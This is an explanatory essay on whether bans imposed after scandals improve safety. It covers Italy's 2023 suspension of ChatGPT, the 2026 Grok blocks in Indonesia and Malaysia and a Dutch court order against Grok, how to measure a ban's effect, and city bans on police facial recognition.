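# Technology bans imposed after scandals, and whether they improve safety

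## What a reactive ban is and how to judge one

A reactive ban is a legal prohibition on a technology, or on one use of it, that an authority imposes because of a particular incident or disclosure. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 is an example. On 20 March, a data breach at OpenAI, which runs the chatbot, exposed users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, as AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. On 11 April, the Garante listed nine changes and offered to suspend the order once OpenAI had made seven of them (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

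The breach was the trigger, meaning the event that led the authority to act. The order was a suspension, which temporarily stops one named product or company and usually comes from a regulator. A moratorium is also temporary, but it covers a whole class of activity, such as every experiment of a certain kind on influenza viruses, whoever carries it out. A permanent ban has no end date and no conditions for lifting it. News reports call all of these "bans", which hides a practical difference. A company can get a suspension lifted by changing its product, but a laboratory under a moratorium, however careful it is, usually has to wait for rules that apply to everyone. Laws that prohibit a use before any incident are not reactive bans.

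### Who can order a stop

Article 58 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the GDPR, lets European data protection authorities impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", so the same clause allows both suspensions and permanent bans. They may also order a company to fix its processing in a specified way by a specified date, which is how the Garante imposed its nine conditions. The company can challenge either kind of order in court. These powers cover only personal data, so a privacy authority has to frame any concern about a chatbot as a data problem. When the Garante restated its 2023 reasons in *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), it treated ChatGPT's false statements as inaccurate personal data.

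A communications ministry can block access to a service within its country without the company's cooperation. Indonesia's ministry blocked Grok, the chatbot that xAI builds into the social network X, on 10 January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes operators responsible for keeping prohibited material off their systems, according to RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* (2026). This process has since become slower because Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled on 29 September 2026 that the government must send a notice with its reasons before it cuts access to electronic information, as Wisesa reported in *MK* (2026).

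Courts can act when regulators have not, and an injunction can be much narrower than a ministry's block. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits, a Dutch centre for victims of online abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly on Grok. On 26 March 2026, after a fast-track hearing for urgent matters, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that failed to comply. The order did not restrict the rest of the chatbot.

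Export controls regulate who may receive a technology, but their practical scope can differ widely from their legal scope. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Fable and Mythos models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, although the order concerned foreigners.

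City councils and research funders have weaker powers. A council can forbid its own departments, including the police, to buy or use a tool, but it has no authority over federal agents or the next town's police. A funder can only refuse to pay for an experiment, so privately financed laboratories and laboratories abroad remain free to carry it out.

### Four ways a ban ends

Some bans expire, either because a moratorium reaches the end of its term or because the law contains a sunset clause, which ends it on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Nobody has to show that anything has improved before the ban ends, so a company that knows the date can wait until then.

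Conditional lifting means that the authority ends the ban in return for stated changes, sometimes with a threat to reimpose it. The Garante kept the right to intervene again, urgently if necessary, if OpenAI carried out the changes badly. Indonesia let Grok back after three weeks "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision", as Reuters quoted the ministry in *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Of the ways a ban can end, this one gives the authority the most bargaining power, at least until the service returns.

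Lawmakers can also repeal a ban because crime or the governing majority has changed, without any concession from the people who make or use the technology. Or the ban can become permanent, either because an authority makes a temporary order definitive or because nobody gets around to lifting it. A temporary ban can also last so long that users may see little difference between it and a permanent one. The same Indonesian ministry that restored Grok in three weeks restored access to the discussion site Reddit in July 2026, after an 11-year block. Antara News' *Indonesia lifts 11-year Reddit ban after regulatory compliance* (2026) gives compliance as the reason there too.

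### Changes on paper and falls in harm

Whether a ban was worth imposing depends largely on three outcomes. The first is a lasting safeguard, which is a protective change to a product, rule or institution that the ban caused and that still works after the ban ends. A new filter doesn't count if the company drops it once public attention fades, or had planned to add it anyway. The second is displacement, where the banned use continues through a different place, provider or user. A related outcome is substitution, where people replace the banned technology with something else that has its own risks. The third is a loss of regulatory credibility, where companies and the public become less confident that an authority will do what it says and can defend it in court.

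Safeguards are the easiest of these to overcount, because authorities and companies announce changes to policies and filters but rarely report how much harm those changes prevented. For example, the Garante required OpenAI to install an age gate before ChatGPT could return in Italy. The gate relied on the age users entered, so an eleven-year-old could pass by typing a false birth date. The Garante evidently knew this, since it also demanded a plan for real age verification. Someone checking the conditions on the day ChatGPT returned could have confirmed that the age gate existed, but not whether it kept any children out.

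The Grok case shows why a company's list of measures cannot replace a test of the product or, better, a count of victims. To get the service restored in Indonesia, X gave the ministry a written commitment and said it had strengthened technical safeguards, limited some features, tightened its policies and set up incident response procedures, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). Less than two months later, xAI told the Amsterdam court that it had taken measures against the abuse. The court rejected this after the claimant produced a video of a nude person made shortly before the hearing, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. One video does not establish how often the filters failed, and it is not evidence about Indonesia in particular.

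### Why the effect is hard to measure

Even with a good count of victims, we don't know what would have happened without the ban (the counterfactual). The classic example is from road safety. In 1955 a record 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, and two days before Christmas the governor announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence, for thirty days on a first offence. The next year 284 people died, and the governor credited his programme with saving forty lives.

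Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, reanalysed the figures in 1968 and were much less sure. Their main worry was regression to the mean. When a number varies from year to year, an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one whatever anybody does. The governor acted because 1955 was so bad, so 1956 was likely to look better in any case. The fall after the crackdown was less than half the size of the rise just before it. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, illustrated the effect with random numbers. In any such series, the number that follows the highest so far will be lower on average. He advised officials to work on chronic problems and, where a momentary extreme could explain the gains, to wait a year or two before acting, which is close to the opposite of a reactive ban.

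Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with four nearby states. Deaths per head fell in all five in 1956, and they fell more in Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, than in Connecticut, so that year's drop seems to be poor evidence for the governor's claim. Over the following three years, however, Connecticut's rate kept falling while Rhode Island's rose, and regression to the mean does not plausibly explain a widening gap. Campbell and Ross concluded that the decline was sustained but that there was "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it.

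In a hypothetical case, two similar countries count reports of faked nude images each month. After a scandal breaks in both, country A suspends the chatbot responsible until its maker adds a filter, and country B does nothing.

| Reports per month | Average in the year before | Month of the scandal | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (suspension) | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| Country B (no suspension) | 100 | 160 | 100 |

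A's minister can truthfully announce that monthly reports have fallen by 100, or 56 per cent. But reports in B fell by 60 without a suspension, as the fashion for such images passed. Subtracting B's fall from A's, a comparison economists call difference-in-differences, leaves 40. That is still an overestimate, because A's worst month had 20 more reports than B's, and a spike of that sort would have faded anyway. The higher peak may be why A acted and B did not. Compared with the ordinary year before the scandal, A's reports are down by 20 a month and B's are unchanged, so the best estimate of the suspension's effect is 20 reports a month, a fifth of the minister's figure.

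That estimate assumes that what A did had no effect on B, but with software it often does. A company may find it simpler to change a product everywhere. OpenAI applied many of the changes Italy wanted across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, and some of the extra information also reached users outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). Offlimits (2026) claims that the Dutch injunction bars xAI from offering the undressing function anywhere in the world, because Grok does not check where the people in its images live. If the chatbot maker in the invented case had added its filter in both countries, B would also have dropped to 80, and the comparison would have put the suspension's effect at zero even though it had helped twice as many people.

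Displacement causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose A's users moved to providers in B and reports there rose to 115. The comparison would then suggest that the suspension reduced reports by 35 a month, although the two countries together had only 5 fewer.

A ban's effect is also hard to isolate because authorities rarely act alone. According to the Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, xAI had restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers two days before Indonesia's block, and governments from Europe to Asia had already condemned the images or opened inquiries. Malaysia blocked the chatbot too, and Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) lists the European Union, India and France among those looking into it. Any one regulator's claim to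 have fixed Grok deserves suspicion, because so many governments pressed at once that almost no unaffected country is left for comparison.

The way cases are counted can also change. Campbell and Ross cite recorded suicides in Prussia, which rose 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. A scandal that brings a new hotline or a duty to report could raise the number of recorded cases in the same way and make a useful ban look like a failure.

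### Six questions for each case

Few bans on record have good enough data for the kind of comparison Campbell and Ross made. Asking the same questions about each ban at least keeps the evidence comparable.

1. What was the trigger? An unusually bad month calls for more caution about later improvement than a long-standing problem that a disclosure brought to light.
2. What did the authority stop? It may have been a single function, a whole product or a field of research, and companies sometimes withdraw more than the order requires.
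3. What did the authority demand? The demands need not match the trigger. A leak of conversations and payment details set off the Italian case, yet none of the Garante's nine conditions dealt with the security of stored data.
4. What changed, on paper and in use? A published policy answers half of this, and tests of the product or counts of injuries answer the rest.
5. What remained a year later? The interval is arbitrary, but it is long enough for public attention to have gone elsewhere. For Grok in Indonesia, the date falls in February 2027.
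6. Where did the use go? People may have given it up, carried on through another provider or taken to a substitute, and nobody can tell which from figures collected only where the ban applied.

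## The case for suspending first and setting conditions

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, blocked Grok on 11 January 2026, a day after Indonesia did. It had already sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards and better moderation, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. In a statement reported in Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026), the MCMC complained that the replies dealt mainly with ways for users to report images, and not with the "inherent risks" in how the tool was designed and run. It called the block "a reasonable precautionary measure" and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place.

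Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher at a school of international studies in Singapore, defended the Southeast Asian blocks on similar grounds. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, described them as "conditional and corrective", meaning that the governments would restore access once the companies obeyed local law and added safeguards that take effect before an image is generated. Trajano concluded that governments can act against a clearly identifiable risk without waiting for a comprehensive AI law.

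People who hold this view see a suspension as a way to make the developer negotiate, and they do not necessarily want the product gone. Their argument has four premises.

1. The developer knows more about the risk than the regulator does.
2. While the product earns money, the developer has little reason to share that knowledge or to change the product.
3. A suspension reverses this, because each day offline costs the developer money.
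4. A suspension can be undone, while some harms cannot.

### What the developer knows

A regulator can see a chatbot's output, but usually not how the developer trained the model, which filters check a request, how often they fail, or what the company's own tests found before release. A reporting button deals with an image after someone has made it, and the MCMC wanted answers about what happens before that. When Indonesia blocked Grok, the ministry also asked X to promptly explain the harm that Grok's use was causing, according to Bernama's *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over AI-generated deepfake concerns* (2026).

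Regulators may know more than this suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology often carries an old risk. For example, chemists already know the effects of the exhaust gases that an unprecedented manufacturing process emits. The article puts most of the major successes in environmental, health and safety regulation over the previous forty years in this category. Faked nude images are arguably an old risk too. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) notes that South Korea made it a crime in 2024 to produce or even watch deepfake pornography. According to Fortune, Indonesian officials needed only an initial look to find that Grok lacked effective safeguards.

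But the same article lists three kinds of risk that have been harder to manage: those with newly identified causes, those that depend on how people respond to a technology, and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. A general-purpose chatbot has loosely defined capabilities, and the harm it does depends heavily on what people ask of it. An official can also understand a harm without knowing which change to the product would prevent it or what else that change would break. So the premise probably holds more often for remedies than for harms. It fails where the developer doesn't know the answer either, because pressure can't make the developer disclose it.

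### Why asking may not be enough

Chew Han Ei, a policy researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Ang that governments are losing patience with "a release-first, fix-later approach". A developer that works this way collects revenue from the first day and pays for safety only if somebody insists. Volunteering information about a weakness may invite lawsuits and further demands. X's decision to limit Grok's image generation to paying subscribers fits this pattern, because it reduced the number of people who could make the images but kept the function for those who brought in revenue.

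Competition can make a company even less willing to change course. David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote about the control of technology in the 1980s, thought that rivals tend to compete to improve the same design and stop looking critically at alternatives, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

However, bad publicity, lawsuits and the prospect of fines can also push a developer to act while its product stays online. X introduced the subscriber limit before any country had blocked Grok, and it answered each of Malaysia's notices within four days. The MCMC judged that X had not done enough, but this does not mean that X had no incentive to act. The strength of these incentives will differ between companies, and a regulator that suspends a product immediately cannot learn how much the company would have done without a suspension.

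### What a day offline costs

Events in Malaysia went roughly as supporters of suspension would predict. Before the block, X had answered two notices with a description of its reporting tools. Ten days into the block, X's representatives met the ministry and the regulator, and two days later Malaysia restored access to Grok. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that X had by then "confirmed" that the required measures were in place. Indonesia kept its block longer. The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026) reported that on 26 January the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, told a parliamentary commission that the ministry was still waiting for "certainty of compliance". Many other governments were pressing X in the same weeks, so the timing suggests that the suspensions prompted X to act but does not prove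 it.

A ban puts more pressure on a developer in a larger market. Suppose that a fix costs the developer $5 million and the product earns $100,000 a day in Indonesia. If the company expects the ban to last more than 50 days, the fix is cheaper than the lost earnings. Indonesia has about 275 million people and the Maldives about 500,000. With the same earnings per head, the product would earn about $180 a day in the Maldives, and the company could stay away for 75 years before it lost $5 million. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives, praised the speed of the two blocks but recognized this difficulty. In *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*, he proposed that the 39 small island developing states negotiate as a coalition.

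The threat is also weaker if people can get around the ban. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reported that people in both countries could still reach Grok by using private networks or changing settings.

A more awkward problem is that a promise is the easiest thing for a company to offer. Malaysia restored access on X's confirmation, and Indonesia did so on a written commitment. The company's daily losses stop once the service returns, so the regulator has the most leverage before it can observe whether the safeguard works in ordinary use. Indonesia tried to keep some of that leverage. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, said that restoring access was not an unconditional easing and that the ministry could review it at any time, according to RRI's *Indonesia's Government Closely Monitors Grok on Social Media* (2026). This can influence X only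 if the ministry keeps testing the product and X believes the ministry would block Grok again.

The bargaining argument requires the developer to face a daily loss, and a suspension is only one way to impose it. The Amsterdam court instead threatened a daily penalty, which affected Dutch users very little because the rest of the chatbot kept running. Such a penalty works where a court can collect it. A ministry that cannot collect money from a foreign company can still block its website, which may be the best reason for a country like Indonesia to prefer suspension.

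### Mistakes that can be corrected

Meutya Hafid called the use of AI to make fake pornography a form of "digital-based violence", ANTARA reported. Once strangers have copied such an image, adding a filter doesn't help the person in it, but the ministry can restore a suspended chatbot with a single order. An official who is unsure how bad the problem is therefore has a reason to suspend first, because an unnecessary suspension is easier to correct than a late one.

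Collingridge offered a general version of this reasoning. According to Genus and Stirling, he called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and advised decision-makers to prefer options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance. A two-week suspension appears to have low fixed costs.

Suspension also does harm, though, and some of that harm is permanent. People who relied on the chatbot for work or study cannot get those weeks back, and a small firm that built its own service on the product may lose customers for good. An authority may also leave a ban in place even when it has the power to end it quickly, as Indonesia did with its 11-year block on Reddit. The premise also does not hold for every event that leads to a suspension. OpenAI's data breach had already exposed people's conversations when the Garante acted, so a suspension could at most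 prevent another breach. Where the developer can repair the harm afterwards, as with a wrong charge to a customer's account, an order with a deadline would seem to work just as well.

### Why rules often follow incidents

Collingridge's best-known idea explains why it is difficult for a government to demand safeguards before a technology is released. Early in a technology's life, he wrote in 1980, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage, and other scholars call the problem the Collingridge dilemma. People learn more about a technology as it is used, but users also come to depend on it and businesses invest around it. Both then resist changes that would have been easy at the start.

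Collingridge based the idea mainly on nuclear power, the major sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the car, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Reactors and factories take years to build and are expensive to alter. A chatbot developer, by contrast, can change a filter on millions of devices at once. Chatbots become harder to change over time mostly because users and businesses come to depend on them. For supporters of suspension, a scandal involving a fairly new product may therefore be a rare moment when the harm is visible and the product is still easy to change. Collingridge put more weight on choosing technologies that are easy to correct and continuing to monitor them afterwards. A sudden ban is a poor substitute for these measures, but it may be the only option left to a government that has not taken them.

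Politics adds a second reason for the delay. The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a major policy change needs three things at the same time: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with the motive and opportunity to adopt it. He described these as separate streams and used the term "policy window" for the short period when they meet. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that the streams move at different speeds. Public attention can jump to a new problem overnight, while specialists need far longer to draft a solution, work out its costs and make it acceptable to those who must approve it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Experienced campaigners therefore prepare their proposals in advance and wait, "like surfers waiting for the big wave", as one policy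 analyst told Kingdon (quoted in Crossley, 2022, *The opening of a policy window*).

A disaster often creates the opportunity to change policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden calamities that make citizens and officials pay attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Their effects varied a good deal. Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass a law on cleaning up oil spills, until public anger at the visible damage from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ended the deadlock. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its invisible effects and an already highly polarised debate. Cairney and Zahariadis note Kingdon's observation that even a major event may not hold attention unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

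Given these ideas, it is unsurprising that rules so often pass only after an incident. An incident provides evidence of harm that nobody could demonstrate before, and it gives more lawmakers a reason to spend time on the problem, though perhaps only for a few weeks. A suspension suits this short period because a ministry can order one within days, while a law takes months. The suspension may also prolong lawmakers' attention, since a company with a product offline, and users who miss it, will keep raising the subject.

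A ban could equally close the window for legislation, because a minister who has banned something has visibly acted, and the demand for a law may fade as a result. Short windows also favour whatever solution is ready. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, which announced its own ban on 15 January, had all restricted websites before over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, and Trajano credits that experience for their speed. In Kingdon's terms, the block was a solution waiting for a problem. That explains why these countries acted before richer ones, but it isn't evidence that a block was the right response to Grok.

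### The value of a four-week stop

Whether a suspension does more good than harm depends on how likely it is to lead to a safeguard. Suppose, as an invented example, that a product does 100 units of harm and 120 units of benefit a week. Suspending it for four weeks loses 80 units of net benefit. If the suspension leads to a safeguard that cuts the harm by 20 per cent for the following 48 weeks, that prevents 20 units of harm a week, or 960 in all. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 480 units, or 400 after subtracting the 80 lost. With only a 5 per cent chance, the expected gain is 48 units, which leaves a net loss of 32.

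| Assumption | Expected gain from the safeguard | Loss during the stop | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance, safeguard lasts 48 weeks | 480 | 80 | +400 |
| 5% chance, safeguard lasts 48 weeks | 48 | 80 | −32 |
| 50% chance, safeguard lasts 6 weeks | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| 50% chance, but 30% without any suspension | 192 | 80 | +112 |

Here the four weeks offline only do harm, and any benefit comes from a safeguard that outlasts the ban. If the safeguard would last the full 48 weeks, the suspension breaks even with a one-in-twelve chance of securing it. At even odds, the safeguard has to last eight weeks. If the company quietly loosens the filter after six, a suspension at those odds leaves the public worse off on average than no intervention, even though the regulator could have announced a success on the day the product returned.

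The last row in the table accounts for the chance that the developer would have added the safeguard anyway. If that chance was 30 per cent, the suspension contributes only the remaining 20 percentage points. The benefit also shrinks if users switch to a rival. If a quarter of the harmful use moves permanently to one without the safeguard, the 480 in the first row falls to 360, before counting any harm done through the rival during the ban. A daily fine that left the product running would avoid the loss of 80, so it would need only a 42 per cent chance of success, instead of 50, to match the suspension's 400.

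All of this assumes that the product does more good than harm. If it did 130 units of harm a week instead of 100, four weeks without it would be a net gain of 40 units, even if the developer changed nothing. Many people would say that Grok's undressing function does more harm than good, but Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the whole chatbot, including whatever their citizens found useful in it.

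## The case for a permanent ban: police facial recognition

Suspending a product until it has safeguards makes sense only if they would make it acceptable. Some opponents of police facial recognition think no safeguards could do that. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to forbid its police and other departments to use the technology. The ordinance has no end date and lists no improvements that would lift the ban. According to the ordinance, the technology's danger to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" (quoted in *San Francisco bans facial recognition use by police and govt*, 2019). At least 16 more municipalities followed within three years, according to EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns for such bans.

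### How a face search works

Police usually start with a probe photo of someone they cannot name, such as a still from a shop's security camera. Software converts the face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in a database of, say, arrest photos or driving licences. It returns the most similar faces in ranked order, or no match. An officer or analyst then decides whether any candidate looks like the suspect, and detectives should find independent evidence before arresting anyone.

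A facial recognition search can go wrong at each stage. Hartzog and Selinger (2020), in *Testimony in Support of Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in Boston*, warned that police can fill in the missing parts of a poor photo with substitute features, which distorts the result. They also cited a search that used a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson instead of a photo of the suspect. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate the search returns is innocent.

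Large databases make false matches more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of a million faces would then produce about ten false matches. Software ten times as accurate would cut that to one, but a search of ten million faces would bring it back to ten. Hartzog and Selinger cite a federal estimate that the FBI could search about 640 million pictures.

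The human check is weaker than it sounds because the software selects people who resemble the suspect. If detectives put the top candidate in a photo lineup with five people chosen in the ordinary way, a witness will tend to pick the candidate. Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), described this as using "a computer to create a rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

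### What led cities to act

San Francisco's ban was only loosely a reaction to facial recognition. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reports that the city began to re-examine its surveillance policy after police falsely arrested a driver, Denise Green, in a case involving a faulty licence-plate reader. Officials came to see the reader's flaws as part of a wider potential for abuse, according to *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Boston was not using facial recognition when it passed its ban in June 2020, according to *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance* (City of Boston). Both bans were therefore largely preventive, although supporters drew on a series of findings and disclosures.

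Unequal error rates were the best-known finding. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The programs' error rates reached about 35 per cent for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from matching faces, but matching had a similar problem. In December 2019 the US standards institute, NIST, found that many matching algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some demographic groups as for others.

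Newer tests weaken this argument for a ban. The top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in NIST's latest benchmarks, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. That only helps people in cities whose police use one of those algorithms. Algorithms with equal error rates can still make mistakes, and a good benchmark score doesn't prevent errors caused by a blurred probe photo or a badly run lineup.

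Police secrecy was another grievance. In January 2020 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a little-known company, Clearview AI, had copied more than three billion photos from social networks and other websites, and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had used its search tool. Most residents had no way of knowing whether their own police had used it. New Orleans police assured the public for years that they did not use facial recognition, then confirmed that they did, according to a news summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

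In January 2020, in one of the first wrongful arrests to come to light, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after a face search wrongly flagged his driving licence photo. Detroit later paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city had no policy on face searches when it arrested him, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, and his lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant request. Williams's case became public on the day Boston's council voted, so it cannot have prompted the earlier bans, but it gave later campaigns a named victim.

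*More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists the 14 wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States that the ACLU knew of by April 2026. Defenders of the technology can answer that 14 is a tiny share of all searches. New York's police alone ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. But 14 is a minimum, because many suspects never learn that a search led police to them. Kimberlee Williams, who is on the list, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Police did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for a warrant, and the ACLU publicly took up her case with the police almost five years after her arrest.

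### "Not yet" and "never"

People supported these bans for two reasons. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored San Francisco's ordinance, said the technology was "not ready for prime time", which suggests it might be one day. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2020) urged Boston to "press pause now" because the city had no rules on oversight or minimum accuracy. For these supporters, a ban was close to a moratorium, and better software with good rules could in principle satisfy them.

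Hartzog, a law professor, and Selinger, a philosopher, called facial recognition "a perfect tool of oppression". They thought accurate systems might be more dangerous than faulty ones, because police would use them more often and invest more in them. On this view, better accuracy is no reason to lift a ban. EFF made a similar argument on the day of San Francisco's vote, warning that the technology could soon track people in real time even if developers fixed its errors.

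The case for a permanent ban relies on three claims: that the ability to identify everyone discourages lawful conduct, that police will extend searches from serious crimes to minor ones, and that internal rules will not restrain them. Each is partly a prediction about how police behave, so evidence can strengthen or weaken it.

### Lawful conduct under observation

Hartzog and Selinger argued that people may stay away from protests or places of worship if they fear ending up on a watchlist. Facial recognition creates more of this fear than fingerprinting does, because police can photograph faces from a distance, in bulk and without anybody's cooperation. Covering the face in public also attracts more suspicion than wearing gloves.

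Supporters of the technology usually reply that police use it to search for a suspect after a crime, not to follow crowds. Even Stanley (2026) of the ACLU agrees, in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, that US police almost always use it to identify an alleged offender in a photo. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought comparisons with Chinese state surveillance were poorly founded, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. A legislature could also restrict live tracking without restricting ordinary searches. Colorado's law, for example, requires a warrant for continuous real-time recognition in public, according to ID Tech Wire.

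Supporters of a total ban answer that the same software and photos serve both purposes, so only a policy separates them. The fear of being identified at protests has some basis. Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades* mentions recent reports that officers had used facial recognition on demonstrators and legal observers. Those reports do not show how many people stayed home as a result. Hartzog and Selinger offered no estimate, and one would be hard to make because people stay away from protests for many reasons.

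### From violent crime to shoplifting

A search costs little once a department has the software, so police have little reason to save it for murders. Hartzog and Selinger feared that officials would use minor infractions as pretexts for watching journalists and whistleblowers. The known wrongful arrests include cases of shoplifting and bank fraud. However, they don't show that police started with violent crime and then relaxed their standards, because some departments may never have limited searches to violent crime.

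Outsiders can find it hard to check how police use facial recognition, and Milwaukee is an example. *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that Police Chief Jeffrey Norman told a city commission in February 2026 that his department had never used the technology "for anything but violent crime". But the department had been using it since at least 2022, its records went back only to 2024, and managers gave officers their instructions verbally. Nobody could confirm Norman's claim from those records, though it may have been true.

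Legislators can limit police use of facial recognition themselves. Maryland's 2024 statute restricts searches to serious crimes, and Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police uses, according to ID Tech Wire. This seems fairer to victims of serious crime than a total ban, which rules out searching for a kidnapper as well as a shoplifter. Madison, Wisconsin, banned the technology but still lets police use it to find missing children and victims of trafficking or child sexual exploitation, as IAPP's *Wisconsin city bans facial recognition technology* reported. EFF is wary of this approach because "exceptions can swallow any rule".

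### Whether officers follow the rules

The claim about internal rules matters most, because if police reliably obeyed limits on searches, a city could regulate the other two dangers and keep whatever benefits the technology has.

Yu and Wessler point out that departments have long told officers that a match alone is not enough for an arrest, but officers have arrested people on that basis anyway. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Following the rules may not help either, because extra steps such as a lineup can compound the original error, as Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*.

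Detroit is now testing strict rules. After a woman who was eight months pregnant said that police had wrongly accused her of carjacking, the police chief announced in August 2023 that officers would need evidence beyond facial recognition. The settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024 went further. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, police may not arrest someone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They also need independent evidence before they hold a lineup. The settlement required an audit of past cases, and a court can enforce it for four years.

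Yu and Wessler's list contains three arrests by Detroit police, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. That is encouraging, though Kimberlee Williams's case shows that an arrest can take years to become public. Detroit is also unusual in having a judge to enforce its policy, and the court's supervision will end in 2028. Its experience supports strict rules in other cities only if those cities have equally strong enforcement.

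The argument about rule-breaking also applies to bans, since officers who ignore a policy may ignore an ordinance too. New Orleans police used a private camera network for live facial recognition despite a city law against it. But violations of a total ban are easier to identify, because any search breaks it. Under a rule that allows searches for serious crimes, an outsider would need to see the case file to know whether officers had complied.

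### Crimes solved

Police and crime victims make the simpler objection that a ban lets some offenders go free. Castro said facial recognition would make it cheaper and faster to find suspects and missing people. Catherine Stefani, the only San Francisco supervisor to vote against the ban, said amendments had not answered her concerns about public safety, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019). The Security Industry Association, a trade body, credits the technology in its *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) with helping police find missing children and catch dangerous criminals in "countless but underpublicized ways".

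The available numbers are small and mixed. After Austin, Texas, imposed its ban, the city's police asked a neighbouring force for help with 13 searches, some of which led to arrests. None of the searches that other agencies ran for San Francisco police succeeded, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. The private network in New Orleans played a role in dozens of arrests, Stanley writes, while an early trial of live facial recognition in Tampa, Florida, in 2001 did not identify a single person in the police database.

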